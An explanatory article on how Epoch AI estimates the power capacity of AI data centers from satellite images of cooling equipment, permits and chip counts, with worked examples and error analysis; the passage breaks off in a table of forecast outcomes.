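# Estimating data center power from satellite images of cooling equipment: Epoch AI's method

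## What the method measures and why cooling equipment reveals it

Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on artificial intelligence. Since November 2025 it has kept an open database, now named the AI data centers hub, of the largest sites where companies train and run AI models. For each site, the hub gives a location, the likely owner and users of the chips, a construction history, and an estimate of how much electric power the site can use. Much of the evidence for the power estimate comes from satellite images. Epoch's analysts find the cooling equipment around a data center's buildings, identify its type, measure and count it, and work out how much heat it could remove. They then use that amount of heat to infer how much electricity the site can use.

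Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings (less than about 10 km apart, as a rule of thumb) that share a hardware owner or a facility operator and run chips specialized for AI. The largest now have a power capacity of more than a gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), which is about what a million American homes use. Power is a convenient measure of these sites because every chip needs a certain amount of it, so a site's power capacity limits how much computing it can do.

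### IT power and total facility power

A data center's "power" can mean either IT power or total facility power. IT power is the power capacity available to servers, networking and storage. Total facility power also includes the capacity for cooling, lighting and electrical losses.

Engineers usually relate a data center's total power to its IT power with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE). They divide the energy the whole facility used over some period, often a year, by the energy the IT equipment used. That is a ratio of averages, and Epoch needs a ratio of capacities, so it uses what it calls peak PUE, which is total facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. A site with 100 MW of IT power has a total facility power of 120 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, and 140 MW at 1.4. The computers could be identical in both cases, since the extra 20 MW is all overhead.

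Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses those two values as defaults: 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run computing on a very large scale) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless evidence about a particular site supports a different value. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of data center power, the 1.4 is the average of two outside figures, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute's sample of data centers over 30 MW and 1.35 from the research firm SemiAnalysis for AI data centers with Nvidia chips. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, well under the hyperscaler default. Epoch expects the peak ratio to be somewhat higher than the average, since cooling uses the most power on hot summer days.

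Only part of the IT power reaches the AI chips. Epoch's breakdown uses specifications for one Nvidia system, the GB200, and assumes a peak PUE of 1.4. For the 140 MW site above, this implies that about 57 MW goes to the GPUs (the chips that do most of the AI computation), 30 MW to other parts of the servers, 12 MW to equipment between the servers, such as network switches, and 40 MW to overhead.

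### Why outsiders need an estimate

Operators rarely publish power figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on about 500 systems but had power figures from the owners for only 15% of them. Those figures were not comparable, because some probably covered only the IT equipment at full load, while others included cooling and power conversion losses.

Announcements add a second confusion, between what a company has planned and what it has installed. Both problems arise with Stargate, the $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. In April 2026 its seven American sites had more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), but only the one in Abilene, Texas, was running. On 17 April Epoch put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 gigawatts. Five days later a post by Oracle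 implied that 0.2 gigawatts was operational, and Epoch cut its estimate to 0.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that it read Oracle's number as IT power, and 0.2 gigawatts of IT power comes to about 0.3 gigawatts for the whole facility. So in the same week one could correctly describe Abilene as a 1.2-gigawatt site (planned, total facility power), a 0.3-gigawatt site (operating, total facility power) or a 0.2-gigawatt site (operating, IT power).

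A whole facility can draw hundreds of megawatts more than its IT equipment. The developer Vantage gives 1.4 gigawatts of IT power for another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas. Epoch estimates about 2 gigawatts for the whole facility, because summers there are hot and the cooling system, which does not evaporate water, needs more electricity.

Large sites also open in stages, and companies do not always publish the schedule. Abilene has eight buildings, each with 103 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists the first building as fully operational in late September 2025 and the last two in about 1 November 2026. The site's IT power went from 103 MW to 824 MW in those thirteen months, so a single announced figure could not have been correct for the whole period.

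### From electricity to heat

Outsiders can see a data center's cooling equipment, and conservation of energy links the heat it removes to the power the data center uses. Computers do no lasting mechanical work and store almost no energy, so nearly every watt that enters a chip, power supply or network switch comes out as heat. The heat appears at the same rate as the electricity arrives, so engineers can give both in megawatts. If the heat leaves more slowly than it appears, the temperature rises until the equipment slows down or stops.

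AI hardware is especially hard to cool because it is so densely packed. Nvidia's NVL72 rack is a little over two meters tall, covers about half a square meter of floor, and holds 72 GPUs. It uses more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10. Fans and air conditioning can cool an ordinary rack, but air absorbs heat too poorly to cool an NVL72, so modern AI data centers use liquid. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes how this works. A coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and picks up their heat. Outside the rack, the coolant transfers the heat to water, which flows out of the computer rooms to specialized equipment that releases the heat outdoors.

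Satellites can photograph only the last stage. Cooling equipment has to be open to the atmosphere because it expels hot air or water vapor, and at these power densities blowing air out through the sides of the building is not enough. The equipment therefore usually sits on the roof or on the ground beside the building, in long rows of units with fans on top.

Installed cooling is better evidence of a data center's maximum power than of its exact power. A site that can remove only 100 MW of heat physically cannot run 150 MW of computers for long. Chillers on this scale are expensive, so operators also have good reason not to install far more cooling than the computers will need. Some excess is still likely, because operators buy spare units in case some fail, and they may leave room for hotter chips later.

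Cooling capacity, the rate in megawatts at which the installed equipment can remove heat, falls somewhere between IT power and total facility power. It exceeds IT power because power supplies and lighting inside the building also give off heat. It is less than total facility power because some of the site's electricity doesn't produce heat that the cooling system must remove from the building. For example, an air-cooled chiller's fans and compressors release their heat outside. Epoch divides cooling capacity by a factor that corrects for the difference, then applies peak PUE.

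The electrical substation that connects a site to the grid is also visible from above, but it is a less useful guide to current power because builders tend to size it for the finished campus. At Abilene in mid-January 2026, a one-gigawatt substation looked nearly complete, while Epoch judged that only two buildings, with 206 MW of IT power, were operating. The chillers matched the state of the site much more closely. Building 3 appeared to have all of its units, Building 4 about 80%, and the later buildings few or none. Even so, a full set of chillers does not prove that a building's computers are running. Epoch estimates that Building 3 did not start operating until May.

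This argument has exceptions. The standard data center of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover these buildings, but Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as power densities rise. An operator could also, in principle, discharge hot water into a river, but this harms aquatic life, and the Clean Water Act regulates it in the United States.

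### Three kinds of cooling equipment

An air-cooled chiller is a refrigerator the size of a truck trailer. Warm water from the data center gives up heat to a refrigerant, a fluid that boils at a low temperature. A compressor squeezes the refrigerant vapor until it is hotter than the outdoor air. The vapor then runs through coils, and fans pull air across them to carry the heat away. The cooled water returns to the building. From above, the chiller looks like a box with a grid of small fans. Each chiller at Abilene has 24 fans.

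A cooling tower releases heat by evaporating water. It normally works with a water-cooled chiller, which refrigerates the same way as an air-cooled one but passes the heat to a second loop of water instead of the air. The loop carries the hot water to the tower, where it meets outside air and part of it evaporates, cooling the rest as sweat cools skin. In a satellite image, a tower is a block with a few large fans. The chiller may be indoors and out of sight.

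"Air-cooled condenser" is Epoch's term for large dry fan arrays that release heat without evaporating water. Hot fluid runs through tubes, and fans move outside air over them. The fans can be as big as a cooling tower's, so the two are easy to confuse from above. Evaporation removes far more heat for a given fan size, so mistaking a condenser for a cooling tower inflates the power estimate. Epoch made this mistake at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got a figure much too high.

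The choice of equipment also changes how much electricity cooling uses. Air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two, so a site that avoids evaporation tends to have a higher peak PUE, meaning it needs more total facility power for the same IT power. At least six of the seven Stargate sites avoid evaporation by using closed loops, in response to public concern about water.

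### Capacity is not consumption

Everything so far concerns capacity, meaning the power a site could use with all its equipment at full load. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, because chips sit idle part of the time and equipment goes down for maintenance. The 140 MW site in the earlier example would therefore average 84 to 112 MW. Grid operators need to know capacity so they can prepare for the worst hour, while anyone estimating electricity bills or emissions needs average consumption.

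An ordinary photograph of a chiller cannot show how hard it is working, so the method estimates capacity, and the 60 to 80% range has to come from elsewhere. Epoch's wording sometimes blurs capacity and actual draw. Its summary of the hub describes Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, as "drawing" 1,246 MW, although that number is a capacity. However, the notes to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* state that the chart does not show actual power draw.

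### How the hub grew, and why its early figures look too big

Epoch's first attempt at this kind of tracking was the GPU clusters database, released in 2025 and described by Pilz and colleagues. It drew on company announcements, press reports and existing lists of supercomputers, not on cooling equipment. Where owners had not disclosed a system's power, the researchers multiplied the number of chips by each chip's rated power, then by 2.03 for the rest of the computing hardware, then by a PUE. The results agreed well with the owners' figures where both existed, with a correlation of 0.97. But the calculation required somebody to have disclosed the number of chips.

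The new database was meant to remove that dependence. Epoch AI launched it on 4 November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub, with 13 large sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) states that the hub differs from the older database by independently verifying capacity and construction progress through satellite imagery and permits. The hub covered 75 sites by early August 2026, 86 by mid-September, 96 on 27 November and 99 on 30 November. Most were still American, but some were in other countries, such as Malaysia. Those 99 sites have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts of total facility power, compared with New York City's peak demand of about 11 gigawatts.

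Between the launch and those totals, Epoch changed its headline figure from total facility power to IT power, which is smaller for the same site by a factor of about 1.3 on average. The Stargate report of April 2026 still used total facility power. Sites therefore appear to shrink when old figures are compared with new ones. Abilene's figure, for example, was 1.2 GW in April 2026 and 824 MW in November, for the same eight buildings.

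Old forecasts can also look wrong if forecasts of total facility power are compared with figures for IT power. At launch, Epoch expected five sites, including Abilene, to pass one gigawatt of total facility power during 2026. By the end of November, the hub listed only two sites with more than 1,000 MW of IT power, Colossus 2 and Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana. Abilene had 824 MW of IT power, which is about 1,150 MW of total facility power at the peak PUE of 1.4 that Epoch's data imply for the site. Abilene therefore did pass one gigawatt, some months after the July date in the forecast.

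The downloadable data uses similar column names for IT power and total facility power. In the table of sites, "Current power (MW)" is IT power. In the table of dated milestones, "Power (MW)" is total facility power, and IT power has its own column. For Abilene with two buildings running, the milestones table lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of total facility power.

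## From a satellite image to a figure in megawatts

### Finding and confirming a site

Epoch's analysts usually learn of a data center from a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or an existing database, which often gives only a town or county as the location. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, Epoch AI knew only that some of them were in Madison County. The analysts scanned satellite images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon data center Epoch had already identified in Indiana. When they can't find a site by scanning images, the analysts use AI tools to search permits and other documents for an address. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Prometheus, a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft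 sites in the same business park.

A data center can look like a warehouse or a factory from above, so Epoch looks for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. The generators are rectangular boxes in a row beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks. They have no fans on top, which helps distinguish them from cooling units. American substations look like gray slabs covered with boxes and cables, while Chinese ones are often indoors.

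The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. It casts doubt on finding data centers from images alone, because many of the buildings are too generic to recognize without a lead, which Epoch had in Madison County.

The amount of cooling can also help distinguish AI buildings from ordinary data centers. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has three zones. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, two have enough cooling to suggest AI work and the third does not.

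### Getting a sharp enough image

An image's resolution is the width of ground that each pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at 10 meters per pixel. Because a large data center can be hundreds of meters long, these images can show land clearing, new buildings and finished roofs, but they are too coarse for counting cooling equipment. The cooling tower fans at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, are 5.5 meters across, so a whole fan could fit inside one pixel.

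Even a road can be hard to recognize at 10-meter resolution. In a Sentinel-2 image of a construction site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the Federation of American Scientists could make out the perimeter and a dark line inside it. A sharper image from a month later showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

At 30 centimeters per pixel, one of the Omaha fans is about 18 pixels wide. Epoch AI prefers images at least that sharp, because they show how many fans each cooling unit has. The Federation of American Scientists considers 50 centimeters enough to identify a data center's main features, but warns that the small fans on air-cooled chillers are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimeters per pixel.

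Google Earth has sharp images for free, but its users cannot choose the dates, so Epoch also buys images from satellite operators such as Airbus and Vantor, mostly through a company called SkyWatch. It can buy an existing image or pay for a satellite to take a new one. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and from hundreds to several thousand dollars for a recent high-resolution image. Clouds can also block the view. Sharp images are therefore much scarcer than the less detailed free ones. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists five sharp images for a construction history that starts in November 2021.

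### Identifying, counting and measuring the equipment

Epoch uses different models for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers, so the analysts first have to identify the type of cooling. Some sites have both. When a satellite image leaves doubt, Epoch sometimes uses video or thermal images from drones. Condensed water vapor is another clue, because dry equipment would not produce it. Epoch saw vapor above some of the towers at Horinger.

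Next they count the units and the fans on each one, and they measure the fans' diameter and the unit's floor space where the model uses those figures. Small errors in diameter matter because the air a fan can move depends largely on its area, which grows with the square of the diameter. Measuring a 5.5-meter fan one 30-centimeter pixel too wide overstates its diameter by about 5% and its area by about 11%.

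### From fans to megawatts

To turn these measurements into cooling capacity, Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted regressions to them. A regression is a formula that predicts one quantity from others, fitted to match known examples as closely as possible. Here the examples are products whose specifications list their size, fans and rated cooling capacity. For an air-cooled chiller, the formula predicts capacity from the number of fans. This works because manufacturers generally make a chiller more powerful by adding coil and fans to blow air across it. The analysts don't need to know the make or model, which they can rarely identify from satellite images.

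Two further formulas convert the capacity of one unit into power for the site:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is the correction for heat from equipment other than IT, and peak PUE is 1.2 or 1.4 by default.

Epoch's *Methodology* gives no value for the cooling overhead, but SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* has a rule of thumb that allows a rough estimate. Cooling uses 60 to 80% of a data center's non-IT electricity, and electrical losses, lighting and offices account for the rest. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site with 100 MW of IT power has 40 MW of overhead, of which 8 to 16 MW is not for cooling. If all of that 8 to 16 MW turns into heat indoors, the cooling equipment must remove 108 to 116 MW of heat, so the cooling overhead is about 1.08 to 1.16 times the IT power. This example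 is for a site with air-cooled chillers, and Epoch may use a different value.

### A worked example: Google in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates its model with a building at Google's Omaha site. According to the caption of a satellite image, the building has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and the model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. Epoch compares this with a permit that allows 144,480 gallons of water per minute to flow through the towers. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat. At that rate, the permitted flow corresponds to about 212 MW, which differs from the model's estimate by less than 1%.

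However, seven towers have only 14 fans, so 210.5 MW would mean about 15 MW per fan, twice what the permit implies. The permit holder is Westwood Solutions, which DatacenterDynamics' *Google filing to expand data center site in Omaha, Nebraska* identifies as a Google company. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025) lists 14 towers in Buildings 1 and 2. They have 28 cells (a cell is the part of a tower that one fan serves), each with a flow of 5,160 gallons per minute. That converts to 7.6 MW per fan, so the 212 MW is the capacity of two buildings.

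The caption most likely describes one building but gives the model's total for both. Epoch AI's page for the site assigns 79 MW of IT power to each building, and 210.5 MW of cooling would be far too much for that. The table assumes that 210.5 MW covers both buildings. If the model instead produced 210.5 MW for seven towers, its result was about twice the permit's value, and Omaha would be evidence against the model's accuracy.

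| | One building | Buildings 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | 7 | 14 |
| Fans | 14 | 28 |
| Permitted water flow (gallons per minute) | 72,240 | 144,480 |
| Cooling capacity from the permit | 106 MW | 212 MW |
| Cooling capacity from Epoch's model | 105 MW | 210.5 MW |
| IT power, as Epoch lists it | 79 MW | 158 MW |
| Total facility power, at a peak PUE of 1.2 | 95 MW | 190 MW |

Dividing 210.5 by 158 gives an implied cooling overhead of about 1.33. This is well above the rough range for air-cooled chillers, partly because a water-cooled chiller passes its compressor's heat to the cooling tower instead of straight to the outdoor air, so the tower has to remove that heat too. Engineers allow for this by defining a cooling tower ton as 25% more heat than an ordinary ton of refrigeration.

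Compressor heat cannot account for all of the difference. Cooling capacity should be lower than total facility power, but the table lists 105 MW of cooling capacity per building and only 95 MW of total power. Google may have installed spare towers, or Epoch may use a higher peak PUE for this site than its default. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the two buildings would have a total facility power of 221 MW instead of 190 MW.

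The agreement with the permit is also better evidence of the towers' size than of their cooling capacity in operation, because the permit gives a flow of water and not an amount of heat. The heat removed also depends on how much the water cools in the tower. The convention of 3 gallons per minute per ton assumes a drop of 10°F (5.6°C). If Google's towers cool the water by 15°F, the same flow removes about 318 MW.

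Epoch AI estimates that a third building at the site began operating at the end of June 2026. It lists 79 MW for this building too, which brings the site's total to 237 MW of IT power. Its analysts noted that the new building's towers were "spaced apart in an unusual way". In July, according to the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC*, the state proposed to let the company build another 24 towers with two cells each.

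### How large the errors are

When Epoch AI launched the hub, it wrote that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". Its *Methodology* gives several margins of error, some much wider than others.

The widest uncertainty comes from the product specifications. According to Epoch AI, a unit's actual cooling capacity can be up to twice or as little as half what the model predicts, depending on the "operating point". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an earlier wording that had "fan speed" instead. A faster fan moves more air and removes more heat, but an image shows at most that a fan is turning, not how fast it can turn. At Horinger, Epoch AI treated colored motion artifacts on some tower fans as a sign that a building was operating. Weather also matters, since a tower evaporates less water in humid air and a dry unit sheds less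 heat in hot air. Epoch AI has to assume typical conditions, so two identical units get the same estimate even if their operators run them very differently.

Epoch AI has not seen errors of a factor of two in practice. It calls its estimates "near-perfect" in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, one of which appears to be Omaha, with the reservations above. For other sites, it compared the model's predictions with a less direct reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips. The predictions were between 77% and 118% of those values, so an estimate of 100 MW in this group could correspond to a reference value of about 85 to 130 MW.

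That range is not an independent test of the model, because Epoch had already tuned the model on the same reference data. The tuning, which also drew on theoretical considerations, reduced the largest error. A model usually fits the data it was tuned on better than new data. A fairer test would apply the finished model to sites not used in the tuning.

By Epoch's more cautious figure, 80% of IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means a true value between about 71 and 140 MW. Estimates of total facility power have a further source of error, because the analysts often have to assume the peak PUE.

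The Federation of American Scientists offers another comparison, for Colossus 1, the older of SpaceXAI's two big Memphis sites. It reports that Epoch's calculations range from about 200 to 500 MW and describes this as in line with a published capacity of 300 MW. This is weak support, because a range that wide would also fit a much smaller or much larger site. It is also not independent, because the report's author had contributed to the hub, including by analyzing and labeling its satellite images.

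Colossus 1 was also hard to read in the report's image from October 2025, because the site then had both chillers and cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* says that workers had removed some of the chillers by September while adding large towers, and had disconnected or removed all the chillers by February 2026. Anyone who added up all the equipment in the October image would have counted some chillers along with their replacements. Epoch now lists 340 MW of IT power for the site, based on disclosed chip numbers as well as cooling. Anthropic, which rents all of the site's computing capacity, gave a figure of "more than 300 MW" in May 2026, and Epoch presumes this is also IT power.

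### Misidentified and hidden cooling

The factor of two from product specifications applies only if the analysts have identified the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Counting the equipment more carefully or measuring the fans more exactly would not have helped. Epoch could tell the estimate was wrong because it was so extreme. If the same mistake had produced a plausible number, the analysts would have needed a permit or other evidence to catch it.

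Amazon's standard data center buildings pose the opposite problem because they have no obvious outdoor fans to count. Applied literally, the formula would give them an IT power of zero, so Epoch AI has to estimate their power from other evidence. This gap matters because Amazon is one of the largest builders of AI data centers and reuses its designs. Epoch recognized the site in Madison County, Mississippi, because its buildings resembled Amazon's in Indiana.

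## Checking the estimate and dating the construction

For Amazon's buildings, that other evidence consists of documents, construction progress and information about chips. Epoch also uses the same kinds of evidence elsewhere to check cooling-based estimates and to work out when each building started running.

### What permits, power equipment and company statements show

American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute the air. The permit documents give the number of generators and the power of each. Operators often buy enough backup for the whole site at peak load, so adding up the generators' capacities gives an estimate of total facility power. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. A site with 100 MW of generators could use 200 MW if the operator backed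 up only half of its load.

Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, which satellites cannot show before construction starts. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* takes its power figures for 14 future buildings from an air permit filed in May 2026. But developers change their plans, and many local governments and countries do not put such documents online.

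Companies do not always keep to their permits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, officials had offered Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35, so anyone relying on the permits would have missed more than half of them. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October 2025 shows 12.

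Analysts can count a site's gas turbines by their exhaust stacks and multiply the count by each turbine's rated output. The total can be too low if the site also draws grid power, and too high if some turbines are spares or not yet connected.

The size of a substation gives a rougher indication. Because the local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one planned substation at Colossus 1, the Federation of American Scientists could infer the same capacity for a nearby substation of about the same size. This agreed with the utility's plans.

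Company statements can give a data center's power directly, or its number of chips. When Epoch AI knows the number of chips, it multiplies that number by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to include the rest of the IT equipment. It trusts this calculation more than the cooling model, but companies seldom disclose the chip count.

### Estimating power from floor area

A simpler approach is to estimate power from the size of the building. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, studied 403 large American sites. For the six missing a capacity figure, they used a machine learning model that predicts capacity from floor area, climate and electricity grid region. Across all 403 sites, total facility power averaged about 1,600 watts per square meter of floor.

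AI buildings can use far more power per square meter than that average. Microsoft's data center in Fayetteville, Georgia, has more than one million square feet (93,000 square meters), according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). At 1,600 watts per square meter, one million square feet would need about 150 MW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives 321 MW of IT power alone for the two buildings that opened in October 2025. Floor area is a poor guide to the power of a single AI site because rack density matters so much, though it may work well enough for filling six gaps in a national total.

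### How Epoch dates a building

Construction starts with land clearing, which is visible in Sentinel-2 images, available roughly every three days. The next clear milestone is a finished roof. Workers then have to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network, and Epoch AI allows 150 days for this by default. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI postpones the date it estimates the data center will be ready until it has evidence of both.

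Dating a building can require a lot of judgment, as with Buildings 17 and 18 at New Carlisle. Epoch assumed that workers finished the roofs a month after an image from 23 December 2025. It added the usual five months, then four more to allow for final testing and the incomplete equipment around the buildings. The resulting date, 19 October 2026, is less precise than it looks because it comes from adding up these allowances, not from a report that the buildings had started operating.

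Dates further ahead are even less certain. Epoch expects Buildings 19 to 32 at New Carlisle to be running in March 2028. It says several of their foundations were visible in May 2026, and that the earlier buildings took 22 months to go from that stage to running. But its notes on an image from 3 June 2026 describe the same land as bare, with no foundations. If those notes are right, March 2028 may be too early.

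Epoch also looks for signs that a finished building is running. Vapor and moving fans can help, as at Horinger. Vehicles can help too, since trucks and construction equipment suggest unfinished work, while rows of parked cars suggest a building in use. The Federation of American Scientists considers vehicles weak evidence, because they show only that staff are probably on site.

Infrared video can give stronger evidence. Meta's Prometheus site houses some of its chips in large weatherproof tents. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes a drone video from 31 August 2026 in which the roof vents of four tents were bright in infrared, while those of two neighboring tents were not. The video also suggested that turbines with a capacity of 138.8 MW were running at the 200 MW gas plant that serves all six. The two observations agree well, since four of six tents is 67% and 138.8 of 200 MW is 69%.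 Another 12 tents to the north looked complete, but Epoch did not count them because their own power plants were not ready.

Even with good evidence, "operational" can mean different things, because some companies use the date when a site begins to draw power and others use the date when the first group of computers comes online.

### When a company's announcement runs ahead of construction

Images can also show that an announcement is premature. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of the Ajman data center with statements by its builder, Khazna. The images supported the first statement, announced on 15 October 2024, that Khazna had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the beginning of a road.

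On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But satellite images from 3 April, May and June show the foundations still unfinished, and the visible metal frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In 2024 it had promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but the April announcement gave a date of December 2026 for an "initial project phase".

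### Stargate Abilene

Epoch AI has six estimates of total facility power for each building at Abilene. Some come from direct reports of capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. The lowest estimate is 5% below that and the highest is 29% above.

Crusoe, the company that built the site, disclosed both the site's power capacity and its number of GPUs in a 2024 report, so the sources may overlap. A power estimate based on that GPU count depends on the same company as the reported capacity.

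Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* reports that Oracle, which owns the chips, announced in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings, "representing 618 megawatts", had gone to the customer. That is 103 MW per building, the same IT power that Crusoe had disclosed. Dividing Epoch's 147 MW by 103 MW gives a peak PUE of 1.43, close to the default of 1.4. But the match between Oracle's and Crusoe's figures supports Crusoe's figure more than it supports the cooling model, and Oracle may have been using the same design capacity.

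Epoch AI has found Abilene's dates harder to estimate than its power. In late September 2025, Crusoe announced that the first phase, Buildings 1 and 2, was "live". Epoch AI counted only Building 1, because an image showed cars neatly parked beside it but trucks and construction equipment beside Building 2. It dated Building 2 to 24 December, the expected completion date in a Texas building filing. By mid-January, Building 2 looked as finished as Building 1.

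Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in an image from 24 March 2026, and a filing had given an earlier completion date for Building 4. But fewer cars were parked there than beside Buildings 1 and 2, which suggested that the new buildings were not yet fully running. Even so, Epoch AI counted all four as operational in its April report on Stargate. After Oracle's post suggested that only two were operational, Epoch AI changed its estimated operational dates to late May for Buildings 3 and 4 and from July to November for Buildings 7 and 8.

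Epoch's revised date of late May was also a guess, which allowed one month after Oracle's post. Oracle's later figures provide a rough check. Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene between June and August 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the previous three months, which implies about 69,000 between March and May. The total of 200,000 is enough for four buildings at the 50,000 GPUs per building that Crusoe disclosed, which is consistent with Oracle filling Buildings 3 to 6 in those six months. But Buildings 3 and 4 need 100,000 GPUs between them, so late May was still slightly early unless some of their GPUs had arrived before March.

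The November date for the last two buildings has a similar problem. On 24 March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had in late September. Epoch had assumed an April date for Building 3, seven months after that stage, so it added seven months to 24 March for Building 8. It has since moved Building 3's date to 23 May, which makes the interval eight months. The same reasoning would now give mid-to-late November for Building 8 instead of 1 November.

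### Colossus 2

On 17 January 2026 Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Two days later Epoch posted that the site was running but would probably not reach 1 GW until May. The site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at full power, even in winter. The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the installed cooling at 350 MW. The article includes no reply from xAI, only an answer from the company's chatbot, Grok, that the launch might be in phases.

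The gap was too large for ordinary estimation error to explain. Even if all 350 MW of cooling had been available for IT equipment, the whole facility would draw only 490 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4. Doubling that to allow for the widest error in Epoch's cooling model still gives less than 1 GW.

SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent, later published its own figures in an S-1, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes three phases from it:

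| Phase in the S-1 | Processors | "Compute power" | Epoch's date | IT power of the site so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | about 110,000 GB200 | about 210 MW | October 2025 | 239 MW |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | April 2026 | 490 MW |
| Next expansion | at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 MW | June 2026 | 946 MW |

Epoch takes "compute power" to mean the power of the GPU servers. The three phases total at least 830 MW, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 946 MW of IT power. With only the first two phases, the site would have had 490 MW of IT power, or about 690 MW for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.4. SpaceX's figures therefore support Epoch's doubts about the January announcement.

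They are a weaker test of the cooling model. For June 2026, Epoch's cooling calculation gives about 850 MW of IT power, 10% less than the 946 MW derived from the filing. The difference could be larger, because the filing gives "over" 400 MW for the last phase. Epoch also uses the 850 MW figure inconsistently. Its forecast for 2027 treats the figure as cooling capacity, adding 540 MW of new cooling to reach a total of about 1,390 MW. If 850 MW is the cooling capacity, the IT power it could support would be lower still.

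Epoch also calculated from the gas turbines that the site could support about 900 MW of IT power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* gives about 1,300 MW of generating capacity for Colossus 2. Dividing that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives about 930 MW of IT power, if all the generation is available at once. The dates are less certain than the power estimates because Epoch matched each phase in the filing to images with roughly the right amount of equipment, so the match does not independently test when the phase began.

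SemiAnalysis provided a cleaner test of the general approach because it published its estimate before the S-1 filing. In September 2025, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reported 119 air-cooled chillers in an image from 22 August. It estimated their cooling capacity at about 200 MW, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips. The S-1 gave the same number of chips and about 210 MW of server power.

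The power estimate was a little low, since cooling capacity should exceed IT power, which Epoch calculated as 239 MW. xAI may have added chillers between August and October, when Epoch thinks the first cluster started. SemiAnalysis converted chillers to megawatts its own way, so its success supports the general approach of counting cooling equipment but does not directly test Epoch's formulas.

### How the launch forecasts turned out

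At the hub's launch, Epoch AI forecast the month when each of five sites would probably reach 1 GW of total facility power. The table compares those forecasts with the outcomes. It converts IT power to total facility power using the default peak PUE, which is 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and 1.4 for the other two sites.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome | IT power | Total facility power | Evidence for the outcome |
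|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Late March 2026 | 910 MW | 1,092 MW | Epoch estimate, from how long earlier buildings took |
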